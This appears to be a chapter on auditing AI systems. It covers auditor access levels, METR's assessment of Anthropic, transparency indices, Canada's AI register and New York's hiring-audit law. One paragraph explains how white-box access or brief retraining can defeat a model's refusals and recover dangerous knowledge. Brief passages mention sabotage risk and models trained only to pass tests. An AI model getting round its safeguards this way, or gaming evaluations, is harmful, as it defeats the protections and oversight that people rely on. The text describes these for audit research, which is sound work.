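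*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, describes an audit of this process. Auditors from Northeastern University used their access to pymetrics' code, data and staff to test whether the check worked as the company claimed, whether the models used demographic data as an input, whether an employee could skip the check by accident or on purpose, and whether the data behind it were suitable. They concluded that pymetrics did what it said it did. The company paid for the audit and agreed its scope with the auditors, and several of its employees, including its chief executive, were co-authors of the paper.

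Critics objected mainly to the audit's scope. It tested whether pymetrics met a standard the company had chosen, but not whether the games identify people who will do the job well. Picking candidates at random would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, apart from sampling error. Comparing men with women, or ethnic groups with each other, cannot show whether timed games put disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

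The narrow scope helped because each question had a definite answer that the auditors could find in the code. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, food and health, and found that nearly all had specific standards limiting what the auditor examines. But a company may advertise a narrow result as a broad one. Raji and colleagues give the example of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed to be 100% accurate for every demographic group by a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation, while facing lawsuits over how it had obtained its photographs of faces. They also cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, where HireVue's control of publication led to conflicting accounts of the result.

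Many auditors examine only the model. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Access to information strongly influenced how auditors designed their audits, which suggests that some auditors examine what a company will show them rather than what most needs examining.

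### What deeper access lets an auditor check

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Whether those inputs produce bad outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
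| White-box | Parameters and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether deliberately constructed inputs make it fail, which internal features affect its behaviour, and whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results and details of use | Where a fault came from, whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the company left out bad results |

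Suppose a language model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. An auditor with black-box access can rephrase the request a few thousand times and may never find a wording that works. White-box access makes the search much faster, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to the input would make a refusal less likely. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model on harmless examples of compliance. If it then gives correct instructions, the knowledge was already in the model, and anyone who stole the model could recover it the same way.

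The auditing games described earlier support some parts of this argument better than others. Tools for reading a model's internal activity often helped less than good black-box techniques, while access to training data helped a great deal. An auditor who had to choose might therefore do better to ask for the training data and the company's own test results than for the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have all three.

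Companies reasonably worry about security, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters, or having them work on the company's premises under a strict contract. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements, and add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to read.

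### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that both involve "deep access" can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an auditor has verified and how much everyone still has to take on trust.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. If the hiring vendor had a level 1 audit, readers would have to trust that the auditor's test account ran the same model as the real product, and that the vendor had not withheld unflattering documents. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. They might read the original test logs instead of a summary and ask who can change the cut-off score, but they would still have to assume that nobody had falsified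 the logs.

Auditors at level 3 make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. But they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at level 4, so readers of a level 3 report still have to assume that the company has not organised a careful fraud.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. Most third-party assessments used only public information and public products. When developers allowed more access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe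 through sabotage. METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts, but it said that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

The paper calls levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. One technical problem, which the proofs about black-box tests also exposed, is that an auditor needs a way to confirm that the company really uses the model and records it presents. Cryptographic methods exist for small models, but nobody has applied them to everything a frontier company does. One organisational problem is a shortage of qualified auditors. The paper recommends an accreditation scheme and trials of the higher levels. Its targets are lower, with level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

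Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions, even those reached with a high level of assurance, to become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had deeper access to a company in the autumn of 2026 than it had the year before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. This matters for safety because a company whose models speed up their own development could produce new models faster than people can check them.

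METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the scores included those of unreleased models, and that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and kept control of its methods and conclusions.

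Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

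*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but this was its least certain finding, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

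Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it included "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other companies go faster.

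The redactions matter more here because the public evidence is inconclusive. Benchmark analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to a near tripling. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence it saw but cannot share.

Even so, the public learned something that it could not have learned from Anthropic's own disclosures. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, so it could compare the two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks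 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR has also worked under other terms. To check Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This gives the company more influence over the wording than a right to redact does. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for another report, and the companies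 could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

These arrangements have not prevented criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic nevertheless expanded the relationship, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

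### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR's work at Anthropic depended partly on what employees were willing to say in interviews. A dispute at OpenAI the same autumn was about how freely staff may talk to an evaluator.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject that account and say the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of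 his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company has forbidden them to share. Without the messages and the rules, an outsider cannot tell whether that happened here. Whoever is right, employees who do not know what they may share will probably say less in later audit interviews, and an auditor can't easily detect what they have left out. A written agreement could reduce the problem by stating what staff may tell the auditor and protecting them when they do.

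Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote the 2020 procedure for in-house audits. By February 2021 neither worked there, after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denied, and that Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files. Raji and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that employees cannot scrutinise a company properly when their findings threaten its plans.

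### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor

Companies in other industries have been choosing and paying their own auditors for longer, sometimes with bad results. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that auditors under this system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

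The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone matters. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgement about a frontier AI company. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rely on an auditor's professionalism when the company can hire someone more lenient next year.

Raji and colleagues list independence as only one of five features that distinguish audit systems. The others are how the target and scope are set, what access and legal protection auditors have, what standards govern their work and qualifications, and what must happen after the audit. They warn particularly against copying audits of companies' environmental and social performance, where the standards can be so vague that certification means little. Public bodies, which companies neither choose nor pay, can also fail. The US National Institute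 of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until outside researchers drew attention to the problem. Some products then turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations and relying on donations. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, so it is unlikely to need any one company's fees. However, it does depend on companies for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them, and argues that financial auditors with comparable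 ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whose legal powers a bank cannot cancel. METR can publish a critical report or walk away, either of which might embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot compel the company to produce a document. The complaint about social ties is weaker as a prediction, since METR has twice published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's risk reports, but it is still a good reason for companies to use several evaluators who do not all know one another. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though it chose both of them, as it chose METR.

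Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects and can penalise the accountants who audit US listed companies. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

### Confidential evidence or public evidence

Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help people misuse its models and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and give the public reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that many details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. They would let companies publish a shortened or redacted report, as long as the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator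 receive the full version.

Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions to METR's report is partly a safety argument. If the evidence would show competitors how to speed up, publishing it could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives without seeing what the company removed.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing. An auditor can verify a claim only if the claim is clear and people agree on how to test it. AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Good results on tests of a model's behaviour are hard to interpret, because training may merely have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop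 standards while it depends on judgements whose basis nobody else can examine.

Confidentiality seems to be a bigger problem when experts could read the evidence differently. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so other researchers might weigh it differently. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them, and a second accountant would probably reach a similar opinion. Confidentiality also matters less when the question is narrow, as with pymetrics, where another auditor given the same code could hardly disagree about whether it used applicants' sex as an input.

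A company can release more information without publishing its training methods. It could let a second team, independent of the first, examine the same evidence and report whether it agrees. It could disclose an indicator's growth rate without revealing what the indicator measures. It could promise at the outset to publish redacted material after a fixed delay, since training details lose much of their commercial value once competitors adopt newer methods.

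## What AI companies and governments disclose

Researchers don't need anyone's consent to study what an organisation has published. AI companies publish model cards, as well as longer system cards that accompany a new model and describe its safety tests and safeguards. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. These documents show what an organisation is willing to tell the public, which may differ from what it does.

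### How researchers score disclosure

Researchers usually measure disclosure with a checklist. They list the items an organisation could disclose, search its published material for each one and mark it as present or absent. They then send the organisation its results so it can point out anything they missed. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team launched in October 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies use to build many products.

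*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use and the effects of that use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies then replied, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

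One indicator is whether a company discloses the type and amount of the main hardware used to train its model. In 2024 Meta earned the point for Llama 2 by disclosing that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it disclosed 7.38 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, but not how many chips it had used. That total could mean 1,000 chips running for 7,380 hours or 10,000 running for 738, so Meta lost the point. However, the total hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating the energy used.

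Information can also be labeled "absent" only because nobody found it. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so Wan and colleagues searched for their disclosures both by hand and with an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information that people had overlooked on 13 indicators, but missed information that people had found on eight. Experts also had to remove material the agent returned that only looked relevant.

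### Three years of scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. In 2025 the scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image generator Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for disclosing how much people use their models and for what purposes, and 26% for disclosures about computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training.

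Companies were more willing to publish flattering results. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

The researchers changed the test, so the fall from 58 to 40 reflects more than companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

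The set of companies changed too. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points, while the five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points compared with 17 for the overall average. The stricter indicators could account for some of that six-point drop.

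Six companies appear in all three editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The rise in 2024 also needs careful interpretation because the researchers changed how they collected information. They used the same indicators as in 2023, but asked companies to write reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that these reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The public did learn more, largely because the researchers had asked companies for the information.

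Scores still depend partly on who writes the report. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. This may be because they are more open, but on six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether anyone can download the model, they averaged 4.6 points against 3.5, a proportionally much smaller gap than in total scores. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its five-point fall may reflect little change in its openness.

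The rankings are more informative than the averages because a stricter rule that affects every company equally doesn't change the order. Meta fell from first of the six in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. The strongest evidence comes from specific information that a company once disclosed and later withheld. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Developers also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted wrote reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025.

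No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, although a journal published Wan and colleagues' paper that year. The latest scores therefore apply to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced several times.

### Model cards and system cards

The index covers a few large companies, but thousands of smaller developers also publish models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, analysed 32,111 model documents on that site. Most heavily downloaded models had a model card, but some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, whether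 or not the cards are accurate.

In a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it required. About 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20% discussed interpretability. Many developers have probably never studied the interpretability of their models, so a missing section doesn't necessarily mean that they are hiding something.

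Researchers can compare the system cards that the largest companies publish for successive models. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how staff and automated tools looked for misuse, and that OpenAI might warn, suspend or ban the users responsible. The card for o3 included little more than a remark that the model could refuse to generate an image. OpenAI may well have enforced its rules as strictly as before, but readers couldn't tell from the newer card.

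When companies publish documentation also matters, because people start using a model as soon as it comes out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

### Canada's register of government AI

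Governments disclose their use of AI for a different reason than companies do, since citizens usually cannot switch to another provider. In November 2025, Canada published its first register of AI systems across the federal government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries from 42 organisations.

The register gives each system's name, purpose, users, developer, status and data sources. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many of them search, summarise or translate documents. Government organisations built 43% of the systems and got 38% from vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

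Das and colleagues also found that few entries describe how staff learn to use a system, how often it makes mistakes or how much freedom officials have to disregard it. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag, so travellers cannot tell whether an officer may ignore it or whether it automatically triggers a search.

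Some systems may be missing from the register. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it, but the register has no entry under that name. The department may have described it under another name or decided that it doesn't count as AI. An outside project had counted 303 automated tools in the Canadian government and found published official impact assessments for only 4% of them.

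Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as a set of reliable tools rather than a source of decisions that people might contest. That criticism is stronger for Fuzzy Search than for a translation program. Their method also limits what they can claim, because one researcher did the initial coding and the others discussed it, without calculating how often independent coders would agree. A department that didn't mention staff training may still have trained its staff well, especially as the form seems to have had no field for it.

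The design of a register's form can make omissions easier to see. Helsinki and Amsterdam were among the first cities to publish algorithm registers. Helsinki's, which opened in 2020 with a handful of systems, has separate headings for human oversight, non-discrimination and risk management, so an official who skips one leaves an obvious blank. Canada's register covers far more systems but requests less information about each one, and neither design guarantees that the answers are accurate.

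### Disclosure without verification

A company earns a point on the index for making a statement, whether or not it is true. Disclosure is an organisation's account of itself, so verifying it requires someone else to check it against evidence the organisation could not have made up.

Outsiders can check whether Meta's figures for Llama 4 are consistent with each other. Meta reported 7.38 million hours of training on H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, so training at full power would use about 5,200 megawatt-hours. It also reported training emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 0.39 tons per megawatt-hour, which is close to the average for US electricity. The figures are consistent, but they would be even if Meta had understated the hours by half and calculated the emissions from that lower number. To detect that, an auditor would need the data centre's logs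 or electricity bills.

Meta also reported the same emissions as zero tons because it buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use. Both figures can be correct under their own accounting rules, and readers can't use a checklist to decide which one they should care about.

Critics raised other problems within days of the index's launch. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index mainly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They called it "mostly pay-to-win", because a company could raise its score by hiring people to write about every item without saying anything useful. Their critique appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, which develops open models.

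The 2025 results only partly support that prediction. Companies that put more work into their reports scored higher. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could all afford to hire more writers, scored between 31 and 46, while two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66.

The complaint about weighting is stronger. In 2025 all 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, but only IBM earned one for giving outsiders access to its training data, which is far more useful to an auditor. According to the EleutherAI critique, releasing a model's parameters and training data, the most basic form of openness for many researchers, was worth only three points out of 100 in 2023. The index's creators replied that releasing the parameters earned points on six indicators. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six for GPT-4 without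 releasing its parameters or training data.

Releasing a model's parameters doesn't make a company transparent in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs but averaged only 30 points in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A customer may care most about the terms of use and an auditor about the data, so a single score cannot serve both. Because the researchers publish each company's report, readers can apply their own weights.

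The critics also found errors in the index. It had marked BLOOM-Z, an openly developed model, as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although the model's paper gives that information. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%. Several of the critics had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, but anyone can check the claim about the computers against the model's paper.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) anticipated some of these objections. It warned readers not to mistake a high score for responsible behaviour, accepted that companies might game the index and advised using it alongside other measures. It defended all-or-nothing scoring by explaining that it split complicated topics into several simpler indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) conceded that some scores were probably too generous. A company could earn a point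 by stating openly that it did not share certain information.

The stricter 2025 indicators address part of this criticism. For example, a company that says outsiders can reproduce its test results now has to publish the code and prompts. But a company can still earn a point on some indicators by naming a supplier and explaining that it holds the information. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, also has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers say these partnerships did not affect the scores.

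### What auditors can do with disclosures

Some disclosures let auditors run their own tests. For example, the *AuditBench* researchers didn't have to ask Meta for access to Llama 3.3 70B, because Meta had released the model's parameters. Releasing parameters earns a company one point on the 2025 index.

IBM decided to open its training data to outside parties such as auditors, who could search it for the questions in a published test to find out whether the model had seen the answers. With the other 12 companies, an auditor would have to negotiate for that access or rely on the company's word.

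Even a brief register entry can give an auditor a place to start. Canada's entry for Fuzzy Search identifies the tool, the agency responsible and the kinds of records involved, though it doesn't explain how officers use the tool's flags. A lawyer or journalist can use those details to request the officers' instructions and the tool's error rates.

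## Audit requirements in law and how they have worked

A company can turn down a voluntary audit or publish a vague disclosure without breaking any law, so some governments have made audits compulsory. New York City was the first to do this for commercial hiring software. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law is the best studied of its kind, because researchers have since searched for the audits, interviewed the auditors and checked the figures.

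### What New York employers must measure and publish

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

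The employer must publish a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

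The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Audits do not have to cover age or disability. The median can also be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If half the men and half the women score above it, their rates are equal and the ratio is 1. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers could still interview mostly men, and the audit would not reveal it.

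### How many audits researchers found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for information on 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

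These figures mostly describe professional jobs, because the sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for anything, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants. They also missed two audits that the researchers learned about from the 26 replies to their emails to employers. A real applicant would probably find less, since the students had training and still clicked through 19 pages on average in search of an audit.

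### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and the city's rules define this phrase by how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. The table shows how the definition applies to the screening system from the earlier example, assuming the supervisors' jobs are in New York.

| How the employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
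|---|---|
| The system rejects everyone who scores below 65 | Yes |
| A recruiter weighs the score, experience and references, and the score counts most | Yes |
| A recruiter gives the score, experience and references equal weight | No |
| A recruiter chooses candidates by hand, then lets the score overrule that choice | Yes |

The software is the same in every row. The employer decides which row describes its own practice, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

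An employer without a published audit may therefore be obeying the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and withheld the result, notified applicants by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these would break the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied.

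This also makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but those 26 may not be typical.

Some employers have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

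### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aims but thought it did not work well. Interviewees familiar with the drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers. Campaigners had asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

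Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records, and an auditor may have to persuade the vendor to share them. Some employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. City rules forbid auditors from inferring them, but interviewees said it still happened, often from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could pick the records that gave the best results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

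The interviewees disagreed on who counts as an auditor. Some helped clients prepare their data or advised them on reducing bias, while others thought an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. A few early audits came from another department of the employer, although the city's guidance says nobody who works for the employer can be its independent auditor.

The interviewees said the law did have some benefits. One said it had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly. Many of the interviewees sell audits or related advice, so they have an interest in stricter rules and in audits being seen as worthwhile. But their complaints about data are specific, and the published audits support many of them.

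### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

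In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, which is compatible with the 53% figure because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Those 386 came from 13 reports, so nine low ratios would be enough for most of the reports to contain at least one.

Chance could explain some of the low ratios for small groups. In an audit of 2,000 people, the auditor must include any group with at least 40 members. If a group of 40 and the best-performing group both have a true pass rate of 50%, the smaller group's measured ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 8% of the time. The city does not require a test of statistical significance.

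Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the applicants with unknown details far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s passed, and x other applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

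s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper limit if they all belong to it and passed. In the running example, 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's was 0.8. If the sex of another 200 applicants were unknown, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

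Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many ratios for which the audits can't show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

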